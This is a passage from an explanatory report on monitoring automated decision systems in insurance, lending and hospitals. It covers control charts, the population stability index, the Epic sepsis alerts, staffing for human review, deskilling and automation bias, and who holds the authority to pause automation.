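| True error rate | Expected errors a week | Alarm at 17 in one week | Cumulative sum above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no change) | 8 | 270 | about 300 |
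| 2.5% | 10 | 37 | about 15 |
| 3% | 12 | 10 | about 5 |
| 4% | 16 | 2.3 | about 2 |

The figure of 300 weeks is somewhat too high because error counts have a longer tail above the average than below it. With the exact distribution, the gap between false alarms is probably nearer 200 weeks. That is still comparable to the simple chart's, and the insurer learns of a rise to 3% in half the time. It would have to audit about twice as many decisions to get the same improvement from the simple chart.

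The advantage of cumulative sums shrinks when the decline is large. According to SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a manual for statistical software, they are more efficient for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A rise to 3% is a shift of 1.4 standard deviations, which is within that range. A rise to 4% is a shift of 2.9, and at that size the two charts hardly differ.

Neither chart shows how large a decline should concern the insurer. With a big enough audit, even a rise from 2% to 2.1% would eventually set off an alarm. Managers have to decide what rate is unacceptable and then design the chart to detect it. AEGIS, a framework for medical AI, uses thresholds to define what is unacceptable.

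### Choosing between speed and false alarms

Lowering the alarm level makes a chart detect changes sooner but also produce more false alarms. If the insurer sets the level at 4 instead of 8, it will take just under three weeks to detect a rise to 3%, and false alarms will come about once every 35 weeks.

The insurer can estimate whether this is worthwhile. Finding the problem two weeks earlier prevents about 200 wrong decisions, or 100 a year if the error rate really rises once every two years. But staff also face about 1.3 more false alarms a year. If each takes 200 hours of checking files, that is about 2.6 hours of extra work for every wrong decision prevented. This seems worthwhile if the wrong decision leaves a patient with a hospital bill, but not if it is a $15 overpayment.

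An alarm threshold strict enough to eliminate false alarms can delay the detection of real declines. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of methods for auditing clinical risk models, tried thresholds of 4, 6 and 8 standard deviations in 48 test runs. The threshold of 8 produced no false alarms in one group of patients, but *KAISEN* warns against choosing it for that reason, because a degraded model could go on scoring patients during the longer delay. Average delays can also mislead, because they include only the declines that a monitor eventually detects. A strict threshold can therefore look quicker than it is if it misses the declines that are hardest to detect.

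The middle threshold gave erratic results across three sets of 16 runs with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. All 27 false alarms came from one set, and 7 of the 8 missed declines from another. *KAISEN* therefore recommends no default threshold. Each organisation should choose an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance and calibrate the threshold on its own data from a period when the model was working properly.

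The insurer can set two levels. A total above 4 could start a review, in which auditors look at what the recent errors have in common, and a total above 8 could start a pull-back. Most of the early false alarms would then lead to only a few hours of review. Staff should write down both levels beforehand, and after an alarm they should reset the total to zero only once they have found the cause or completed the review.

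### Harms that cannot wait for a count

Even the faster chart is useless for some errors. Suppose the insurer's software refuses a request for insulin because it has misread the patient's diagnosis. The audit covers 400 of the week's 10,000 decisions, so there is a 96% chance that it will not include this refusal. If it does, the refusal will add only one error to the total.

One confirmed case of this kind of harm should be enough to act on. The insurer could list these harms in advance: a wrong refusal of urgent treatment, a payment to the wrong person, or the disclosure of someone's medical records. When staff confirm a case, they send the affected group of decisions to human reviewers the same day and investigate afterwards. The insurer will sometimes reduce the system's autonomy over an isolated mistake, but that is acceptable if the group is small, because a few days of unnecessary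 review do much less harm than a second patient going without insulin.

The weekly audit will rarely detect an immediate trigger, so the insurer needs another source of information. Complaints are the most obvious one, so staff who answer the telephone have to know what is on the list and whom to tell. The insurer can also have a clinician check every urgent refusal instead of one in 25.

Sudden large changes in volume warrant the same response. The software normally refuses about 200 claims a day, with a standard deviation of about 13. If it refuses 600 by lunchtime, there is no good reason to wait for the auditors' report.

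### Outcomes that arrive months late

The insurer's auditors can tell within days whether a decision followed the policy, but a lender has to wait much longer to learn whether an applicant repays. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100 new customers with an average predicted risk of 5%. The lender should expect 5 of them to default over the next 12 months, and can check the prediction only at the end of that period.

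Even then, the answer may be unclear. If 9 of the 100 default, that is almost twice as many as the lender expected, but an accurate model would produce 9 or more defaults about 7% of the time. A small lender could need several years of loans to detect a moderate decline, and by then the earliest loans would be weak evidence of the model's current performance.

Instead of waiting a year, the lender can compare each month's borrowers at the same point in their loans by counting how many miss a payment in the first three months. Comparing March's borrowers, who have had nine months to fall behind, with October's, who have had two, would make the newer group look better and hide a real decline until its loans mature.

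While they wait for outcomes, many organisations use proxies, which are measurements that are available earlier and usually change with the outcome. The recall rate in the London breast-screening trial was one. Another is the override rate, or how often human reviewers change the software's recommendation. It is available the same day, but it depends on the reviewers as well as the software. Suppose the insurer's clinicians used to overturn 6 of every 110 recommended refusals and now overturn 2. The software may have improved, or the clinicians may have become tired or come to trust it too much. If the software is getting worse while the reviewers pay less attention, the override rate may not change.

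The insurer can tell these apart by having some clinicians decide a random sample of cases without seeing the recommendation. It can also add a few old cases with recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

A proxy based on the software's own output needs to be adjusted for the mix of cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes one method for AI that reads medical images. For each finding, such as a fracture, a statistical model estimates how often the AI should report it, given details such as the patients' age and sex. A cumulative sum then compares the AI's reports with that estimate to detect whether the odds of a report have doubled or halved. If a hospital begins to treat more elderly patients, the resulting rise in fracture reports need not cause an alarm. The adjustment covers only the details in the model, though,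 so a new disease that affects all ages would still look like a fault in the AI.

### The population stability index

Banks most often use the population stability index, or PSI, as an early warning. It compares the customers a model now scores with those its builders used. Staff divide the scores into $B$ bands. If $q_j$ is the share of the original customers in band $j$ and $p_j$ is the share of current ones, the index is

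$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{j=1}^{B} (p_j - q_j)\,\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The index is zero when each band's share of customers is unchanged. Suppose a lender had 20% of its customers in each of five bands, and now has 10% in the lowest and 30% in the highest. The lowest band contributes $(-0.1)\ln(0.5) \approx 0.069$, the highest contributes $0.1 \times \ln(1.5) \approx 0.041$, and the other three add nothing, so the index is 0.11.

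By custom, a population stability index below 0.10 needs no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the index's name and these cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who gave the numbers in an example without linking them to any particular size of shift or to the number of customers. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) found that people were using the cut-offs without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

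Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million sets of customers for each of several situations and counted how often the index reached 0.25. In the "moderate shift" columns, the true value of the index was 0.1.

| Customers | No shift, 5 bands | No shift, 10 bands | Moderate shift, 5 bands | Moderate shift, 10 bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
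| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

With 50 customers in ten bands, the rule would call for a new model almost a quarter of the time even when nothing had changed. This is because, when there is no shift, chance alone gives the index an average value of about $(B-1)/n$, where $B$ is the number of bands and $n$ is the number of customers. Here that is 9/50, or 0.18, which is well inside the range for investigation. Some bank portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers.

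The researchers also object that the rule almost never leads to a new model when 500 customers have shifted moderately. This objection is weaker, because a true value of 0.1 is at the bottom of the range in which Lewis intended investigation, not a new model. With large numbers, the problem is that the cut-offs have no connection to harm. If the insurer calculated the index on its 2,000 daily claims in ten bands, chance would push it above 0.014 only about one day in a thousand. A value of 0.05 would therefore reflect a real change, but the customary rule would ignore it whether or not it mattered.

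Under their proposed replacement, managers state the largest shift they can tolerate, such as a gain or loss of five percentage points in any band. The alarm level then follows from that tolerance, the number of customers and the number of bands. This is an improvement because managers can understand and debate the tolerance. But the new statistic still measures only changes in the mix of customers, not the quality of the decisions.

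Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats anyone with more than two credit enquiries in two months as high risk. A new lender enters the market and checks the whole population for its advertising. Everyone gains an enquiry and appears riskier, although nobody's ability to repay has changed. The index cannot distinguish this from a real change in the customers. It can also stay low while performance falls, for example when rising interest rates make the same kinds of customers less able to pay.

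The inputs to a system in use can change without a detectable decline in its performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* used control charts to follow software that predicts blood-culture results in an emergency department. Over about 3,000 visits, the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its control limits, but none of the performance measures did. With so few visits spread over many months, the charts could have missed a modest decline. Still, a hospital that had switched off the software because its patients had changed would have done so without evidence that the software was working worse.

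A high index is therefore a good reason to review a system, and perhaps to audit more of its decisions, but it is rarely enough on its own to justify reducing the system's autonomy.

### Averages and crowded dashboards

An average can look normal while results for one group get much worse. Suppose the share of the insurer's refusals that are wrong rises from 2% to 6%, while its payments stay as accurate as before. Claimants then receive 12 wrong refusals a day instead of 4. But refusals make up only a tenth of the audit, so the expected number of errors in the audit rises only from 8 to 9.6 a week. The chart with its limit at 17 will take about a year to signal the change.

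A separate chart for refusals would help, but a typical audit includes only 40, too few for a reliable chart. It is better to audit 200 refusals and 200 payments, which keeps the workload at 400. The auditors will then expect to find 4 wrong refusals a week. With an alarm at 11, false alarms will occur about once in 350 weeks, and the rise to 6% will take one or two weeks to detect. To calculate the overall error rate, the insurer then has to weight each payment nine times as heavily as each refusal.

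Opposite changes can also cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a lender whose customers change in two ways at once, one raising their predicted risk and the other lowering it, so an analyst who looks only at the average will conclude that nothing has changed.

Charting everything separately leads to more false alarms. NCSS's *C Charts*, another software manual, warns that applying several alarm rules to one chart makes the time between false alarms very short. Adding charts also shortens it. If the insurer has 20 charts like the first one, each with a false alarm every 270 weeks, it will get a false alarm about every three months, and staff may learn to ignore the alarms.

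Raising every limit from 17 errors to 20 would reduce false alarms to about one in 200 weeks across all the charts. But a rise in the error rate to 3% on any one chart would then take 47 weeks to detect instead of 10. The insurer would do better to let only a few charts, chosen for the harm they measure, trigger a reduction in autonomy, and to use the rest to find causes after an alarm.

### Sepsis alerts at the University of Michigan

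Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large American supplier of hospital records software, scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The University of Michigan's hospital alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6. The model had the lowest level of autonomy, since people still decided on treatment, but each alert took up a nurse's time.

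In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts. Nurses' complaints, rather than a chart, prompted the pause. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, they had complained of too many alerts, at levels that "felt untenable".

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked how far alert counts supported the nurses. They combined data from Michigan and three other health systems, aligned it by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

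| Weeks after first case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so the nurses were right that the volume of alerts had increased.

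The share began to rise a week before the number of alerts did, as hospitals cancelled routine operations and healthier patients left the wards. Their absence explains only part of the increase. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts a day spread over 6,634 patients would have given a share of only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, from COVID-19 cases that the model wrongly flagged as sepsis, or from both.

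*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published four months before the 24-hospital study, calls the alerts "spurious" and attributes them to changes in the patients. The study is more cautious because it did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. It notes that more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have identified people in real danger. Karandeep Singh, who headed the Michigan committee responsible for clinical AI, is an author of both.

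Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* offers some indirect support for the letter's account. It reports on a comparison of nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several illnesses. If the same holds within a single hospital over time, the model probably became less accurate as the wards filled with very ill people. To settle the question, someone would have to compare the share of alerted patients who had sepsis before the pandemic with the share after it began.

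The pause was reasonable either way. Nurses can respond to a limited number of alerts, and the hospital's routine for answering them was designed for bacterial sepsis, which calls for different treatment from COVID-19. If the hospital had written down a limit on alerts per nurse before the pandemic, it would have made the same decision without waiting for complaints.

The hospital also had less to lose than it may have thought, because the model was not very accurate. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test on almost 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. Epic's developers had dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model was partly predicting what doctors had already noticed. A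 control chart started in 2018 would have shown nothing wrong, because charts detect change and the model had been weak from the beginning. An organisation therefore needs a proper test at the outset to know whether the starting level is good enough.

### The sepsis model since the pause

Michigan turned the alerts back on at some point. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model was producing live alerts there until the hospital replaced it with a second version, which Epic had released in 2022. The paper's data on the new version at Michigan begin in November 2024. Each hospital can tune this version on its own past patients, and Epic no longer relies on clinicians' orders in the same way to define sepsis.

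The new version outperformed the original at all four health systems in the study, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. At Michigan, where the new version's AUROC was lowest, only 13 of every 100 flagged hospital stays involved sepsis when the cut-off was set to catch 60% of cases. The cut-off had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital's cut-off would be badly wrong at another.

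Alerts can also distort measurements of their own accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model came into use, which suggests any distortion was small.

Mass General Brigham, another of the systems in the 2020 alert count, avoided this problem by running the second version silently for almost six months in 2024. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an overall AUROC of 0.89 under the definition used to train the model, but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for most of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher largely because 68% of the visits were by emergency patients who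 went home, whom the model easily identified as low risk.

Measured performance also depended on how sepsis was defined. With the same scores and patients, the overall AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that American hospitals use for quality reporting and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. If a hospital changes its definition, measured performance can jump even though the model is working as before. Dutta and colleagues kept each definition fixed, calculated the model's performance every week and found no drift.

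Epic's customers are moving slowly to the second version. In May 2025 the company counted 125 health care organisations using the first version and 78 using the second. By August, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

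## How far should automation be reduced, and can people take over?

When the running total on its chart passes 8, the insurer's rule is to reduce automation, but the total doesn't show which decisions the software should stop making. Sending every claim to a person would take far more staff than the insurer has. Doubling the audit would take few staff, but the software's wrong decisions would still go out.

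### Six responses

The table lists the insurer's options from mildest to strongest. It assumes that each case takes a person six minutes and that a stricter cut-off would send staff the 100 least certain claims each day.

| Response | What changes | Extra cases for people each day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| More audits | Staff check 800 decisions a week, not 400 | 80 | 8 |
| Stricter cut-off | The software passes on more doubtful claims | 100 | 10 |
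| Human approval for one client or case type | A person approves every claim from, say, the new broker | 20 | 2 |
| Human approval for all refusals | The software only pays | 200 | 20 |
| Return to an earlier version | An older model decides | None, once staff have tested it | 0 |
| Full stop | The software decides nothing | 2,000 | 200 |

More audits leave the software with all its authority, so they do not reduce automation. They are appropriate when a suspected problem is unconfirmed, the possible errors are small, and the insurer can correct them later.

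A stricter cut-off helps only if the confidence score still separates good decisions from bad ones. It would not catch errors in the new broker's dates, because the software can misread a date and still give it a full confidence score. In the London breast-screening trial, a higher cut-off brought one service within its limit but left the other far outside.

Requiring human approval for one client takes little work and is precise, but staff have to know where the fault lies. If they don't, requiring approval for all refusals protects claimants from the worst errors while nine claims in ten are still paid the same day. This approval has to cover reduced payments as well as outright refusals, and it doesn't prevent overpayments.

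Returning to an earlier version works well when an update introduced the fault. It needs no reviewers, but the insurer must have kept the old version in working order, and that version must still suit current law and documents. This would not have helped in north-east Scotland, because the hospitals had upgraded their X-ray machines and the AI had not changed.

Stopping a system completely can mean that people decide every case or that nobody decides any. If nobody does, the effect on people depends on what the system was deciding. Job seekers kept their money when the Australian department stopped cancelling payments, but the insurer's customers would go unpaid if it stopped deciding claims.

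### Choosing between them

The choice depends on how much a wrong decision hurts, whether the insurer can undo it, and whether staff can confine the fault to a group of cases. Some likely situations for the insurer are:

| Trigger | Harm | Can staff confine it? | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new law requires a person to decide refusals | Every automated refusal is unlawful, even a correct one | Yes, to refusals | Human approval for all refusals from the start date |
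| A new law bars an input | Human approval may not cure it | Only if some cases never use the input | An earlier version without the input, or a stop |
| A broker sends an unfamiliar layout | Moderate, and mostly reversible | Yes, to the broker | Human approval for that broker |
| The running total passes 4 | Unknown | Not yet | More audits |
| The running total passes 8 and nobody knows why | Moderate, but growing daily | Not yet | Human approval for all refusals, and more audits of payments |
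| Errors rise just after a software update | Moderate | Perhaps not | The earlier version |
| The software wrongly refuses urgent treatment | Severe, and perhaps permanent | Yes, to urgent requests | Human approval for urgent requests the same day |
| Money goes to the wrong accounts | Hard to recover | Not yet | Hold all payments while staff look for the cause |

When a mistake is hard to undo, it is safer to start by holding a wide group of cases and then narrow it. Suppose the insurer finds one morning that two payments went to the wrong accounts, and it holds all 1,800 of that day's payments. If staff trace both errors to one clinic's new invoice by the afternoon, they can release the rest, and most customers will be paid only a few hours late. If the error is reversible, the insurer can start with a narrow group, such as the new broker's claims. It can send those to people, check claims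 from other senders for the same misread dates, and widen the group only if it finds them.

A reduction in autonomy should also have a planned end point or review date. Otherwise a precaution that made sense for three days may last for months because nobody is responsible for ending it.

### Thirty-three reviewers or four

At six minutes each, 2,000 claims take 200 hours to review. If a reviewer does six productive hours a day, the insurer needs 34 reviewers at work to keep up. If 15% are on leave or ill on a typical day, it needs about 40 on the payroll.

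Reviewing the 200 refusals takes 20 hours, which is work for three and a third reviewers, so four people can manage. The total depends on the time per case. If 60 of the refusals concern medical necessity and a clinician spends 12 minutes on each, the work rises to 26 hours and needs five people.

Four reviewers can finish 240 refusals a day, so they can keep up on a busy day. If one of them falls ill, the other three can finish 180, and the backlog grows by 20 a day. After 20 working days, 400 refusals would be waiting, and a new one would wait about two days. This delay is inconvenient, but it grows slowly enough for managers to find a replacement.

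A shortage during a full review is much worse. If $a$ claims arrive each day and staff can finish $c$, the backlog after $t$ days is

$$B = (a - c)\,t$$

and a claim that arrives then will wait about $B/c$ days if staff take claims in order. With 2,000 claims arriving each day:

| Reviewers | Claims finished each day | Backlog after 10 working days | Wait for a new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 14,000 | 23 working days |
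| 20 | 1,200 | 8,000 | 7 working days |
| 30 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1 working day |
| 34 | 2,040 | 0 | None |

Clearing a backlog takes more reviewers than keeping up with new claims. If the insurer starts with 20 reviewers and reaches 34 after ten days, it can finish only 40 more claims a day than arrive, so the backlog of 8,000 will last another 200 working days. With 40 reviewers, it would last 20 days.

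The software would have paid about 7,200 of those 8,000 waiting claims. For most of these customers, a week's delay costs little. Someone who put a $1,000 clinic bill on a credit card at 24% a year would pay about $6 in interest over nine calendar days. But a patient whose clinic will not start treatment until the insurer agrees goes without treatment for that week. Staff should therefore take urgent requests first, then people who have already paid large bills, rather than work through the queue by date of arrival.

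Even if the error rate had doubled, a full review with only 20 reviewers would make thousands of people wait and would prevent at most a few hundred additional mistakes in ten days. Reviewing only refusals prevents fewer mistakes in total, but it focuses on the ones that leave customers with unpaid bills, and payments go out on time.

If managers are short of staff and speed up the reviews to compensate, much of the checking might not get done. Twenty people could get through all 2,000 claims by spending 3.6 minutes on each, and the reports would show no backlog even if the reviews were poor. Using the auditors as extra reviewers would also be a mistake, because the insurer could then no longer measure whether reducing automation was working.

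### Do people lose the skill?

All of this assumes that people can still do the work. A claims handler who has not decided a difficult refusal for two years may need more than the six minutes allowed, or be less accurate than before. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

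Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI for spotting growths. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations without AI in the three months before its introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, when doctors were getting used to the software.

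The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations on days without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and a fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study did not randomise doctors to use AI or avoid it, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same months. Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the workload could have tired the doctors. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could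 lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have just changed their habits.

Another reason for caution is that on days when the AI was on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the original 28.4%. If the only problem had been that they missed the software's help, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. Either they had become less attentive on all days, or the patients differed in ways the adjustment did not capture. The average number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

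A Norwegian trial had a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

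| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group, but the trial was too small to rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes everything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and they also had up to two years to improve through ordinary practice.

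The two designs correspond to partial and full pull-back. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and with it on others, much as claims handlers would if the insurer sent them one broker's claims and automated the rest. The Norwegian doctors lost the AI altogether, as claims handlers would if the insurer stopped automating entirely. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the software is removed. But their last phase lasted for months, so its average could hide a poor first week, which is when an insurer in trouble would most need its staff.

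Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) discuss the Polish study in a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors who leave one task to a machine may be using their attention well elsewhere, and that this becomes unsafe only when hospitals let doctors lose the ability to do the task unaided. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of work with the AI switched off. The Polish researchers replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and called for better trials.

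The insurer doesn't have to wait for those trials. On one day a month, its claims handlers could decide all 200 refusals without seeing the software's answer, which would take 20 hours. This would keep them in practice and show how often they are wrong. If they make mistakes in 5% of refusals and the faulty software makes them in 6%, giving them the work will prevent very few mistakes.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

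After most reductions in autonomy, reviewers still see the software's recommendation and may simply follow it. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people who each chose three of five job applicants to interview. Four of the five were equally qualified. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When simulated AI advice strongly favoured one race, their choices followed it around 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no real vacancy to fill, so professionals might be more careful. Human review of AI recommendations is common in hiring, however. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

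An experiment with professionals was hardly more encouraging. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had about 1,400 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany make lending or hiring decisions. Some received advice from a model trained only for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, and others from a model trained to be fair. The staff were equally likely to follow either model. In interviews, participants tended to put their employer's interests before fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software.

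The effort needed to correct a suggestion also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Many claims systems have this flaw, because reviewers can agree by pressing one button but must fill in a form to disagree.

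In health care, how well people judge AI advice varies with the people and the task. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study, mostly of nurses, in which participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with an experiment on 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and followed it more when it was right. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, which may explain the difference.

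Reviewers who have worked with a faulty system may have absorbed some of its faults, so their experience of its mistakes may help less than one would hope. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians treated a series of simulated patients whom an AI had labelled as more or less sensitive to a drug. The labels were wrong, because the drug worked equally well for both groups. The physicians still gave it more often to the "sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the drug had no effect on anyone.

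Other people often overrule software. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI advice to judges, cites several recent studies that found frequent overrides, and an earlier laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Reviewers can reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, so overruling software does not necessarily correct its errors. In another experiment the paper cites, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone.

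For the insurer, the value of human review depends on the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch. Suppose the software's wrong refusals have risen from 4 a day to 12, and reviewers now check every refusal before it is sent. If they catch half of the mistakes, as the participants in the nurses' study did, 6 wrong refusals a day will still go out. Even with four full-time reviewers, claimants would be worse off than before the fault appeared. The reviewers would have to catch two thirds of the mistakes to bring the number back to 4 a day.

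The insurer can check this beforehand by planting errors, but chance has a large effect on a small test. A team that catches 35 of 50 planted errors (70%) might have a true rate anywhere from 57% to 83%. A team with a true rate of two thirds would catch 40 or more only about 3% of the time, so 40 is a reasonable pass mark.

Several changes can raise the rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before they see the recommendation, give a reason whether they agree or disagree, and have a workload that leaves time to think. It also advises auditing a sample of the cases in which they agreed. Hiding the recommendation at first is probably the most effective change, because reviewers cannot defer to an answer they have not seen. Requiring a reason either way means that disagreeing no longer takes more effort than agreeing,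 though reviewers may soon start pasting in the same sentence.

### Does human oversight give false assurance?

Ben Green, a legal scholar and computer scientist, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws (Green, 2021). First, people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, because the policies assume that they can, agencies feel free to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, and vendors and managers can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes a later remark by Ben Green that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

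Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this case and approve or reject it before the agency could start using the algorithm.

One reply is that oversight works only under certain conditions, so the law should require them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four: the overseer must have enough power over the system and its effects, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The ICO's test for meaningful involvement overlaps with the first two. Green could answer that a tired reviewer with a queue of 200 files will rarely meet all four, and that an organisation can write the conditions into a policy without meeting any of them.

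A second reply is that people do more than catch errors. A claimant can explain an unusual situation to a person, and a named official is answerable for the result. In the Australian case, the law required somebody to weigh the job seeker's circumstances, and better software would not have met that requirement. But this defence depends on the person listening, and the Ombudsman's observations of Services Australia's interviews suggest that interviewers sometimes did not.

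Green's criticism also applies less to a temporary pull-back than to permanent oversight. Someone who watches a system that is nearly always right finds few mistakes and soon stops looking. After an alarm, reviewers know there are mistakes to find, and the insurer can tell them what to look for, such as dates a broker writes with the day first. Their task is also short. This should help, although none of the experiments above tested it. If the pull-back lasts for months without a diagnosis, the reviewers will be in the position Green describes.

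Neither reply removes the need for the evidence he demands. An insurer that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether their approval prevents errors or only delays decisions. It should not tell a regulator or its customers that reviewers are preventing the errors until it has counted how many they prevent.

### Who can stop the system?

The manager who runs the process is the natural person to order a reduction in automation, because they know it best. But they also have strong reasons to wait. The insurer judges its head of claims on speed and cost, and a full review would take 200 hours of staff time on the first day. Carrying on harms claimants instead, and they may not complain for weeks. The manager may also have argued for the software, and stopping it can look like admitting a mistake.

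Stopping a system that turns out to be sound is also harder for the manager to defend than letting a faulty one run, because everyone notices the backlog, while there is usually a reason on file for having waited. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI also quoted by the Science Media Centre, makes a similar point about doctors, who may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend a decision to overrule it.

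The insurer should therefore give the authority to someone who isn't judged on the claims department's targets, such as the head of risk, with a deputy for nights and holidays. This person must be able to reduce automation immediately, without anyone else's approval. The head of claims can object, but only after the reduction has started. Restarting should require more people to agree than stopping does, because an unnecessary hour of human review does little harm, while restarting too early can repeat the original harm.

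The triggers that the insurer has written down in advance should take effect without anyone having to decide. Once the running total passes 8, refusals go to people by default, and anyone who wants an exception has to ask for it in writing. Trading firms have long had emergency stops for the same reason. Automatic triggers also leave the designated person free to deal with cases that the rules don't cover.

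Claims staff and telephone operators also need a quick way to reach this person. Hospitals learned from nurses, not charts, that sepsis alerts had become unmanageable. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson and colleagues recommend both a governance committee with members from several disciplines and a way for frontline staff to report a suspected shift and start a formal review. A committee is well suited to diagnosing the cause and choosing the remedy, but not to making the first decision, because it may not meet for several days.

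Whoever has the authority to pause automated decisions also needs a switch that works. DEWR paused one kind of cancellation, but its software still cut off 45 people. The insurer can test its switch twice a year by sending a real day's refusals to staff, without warning the team, and checking that the software issues none itself. The monthly practice day can double as this test.

### NIST and the EU's AI Act

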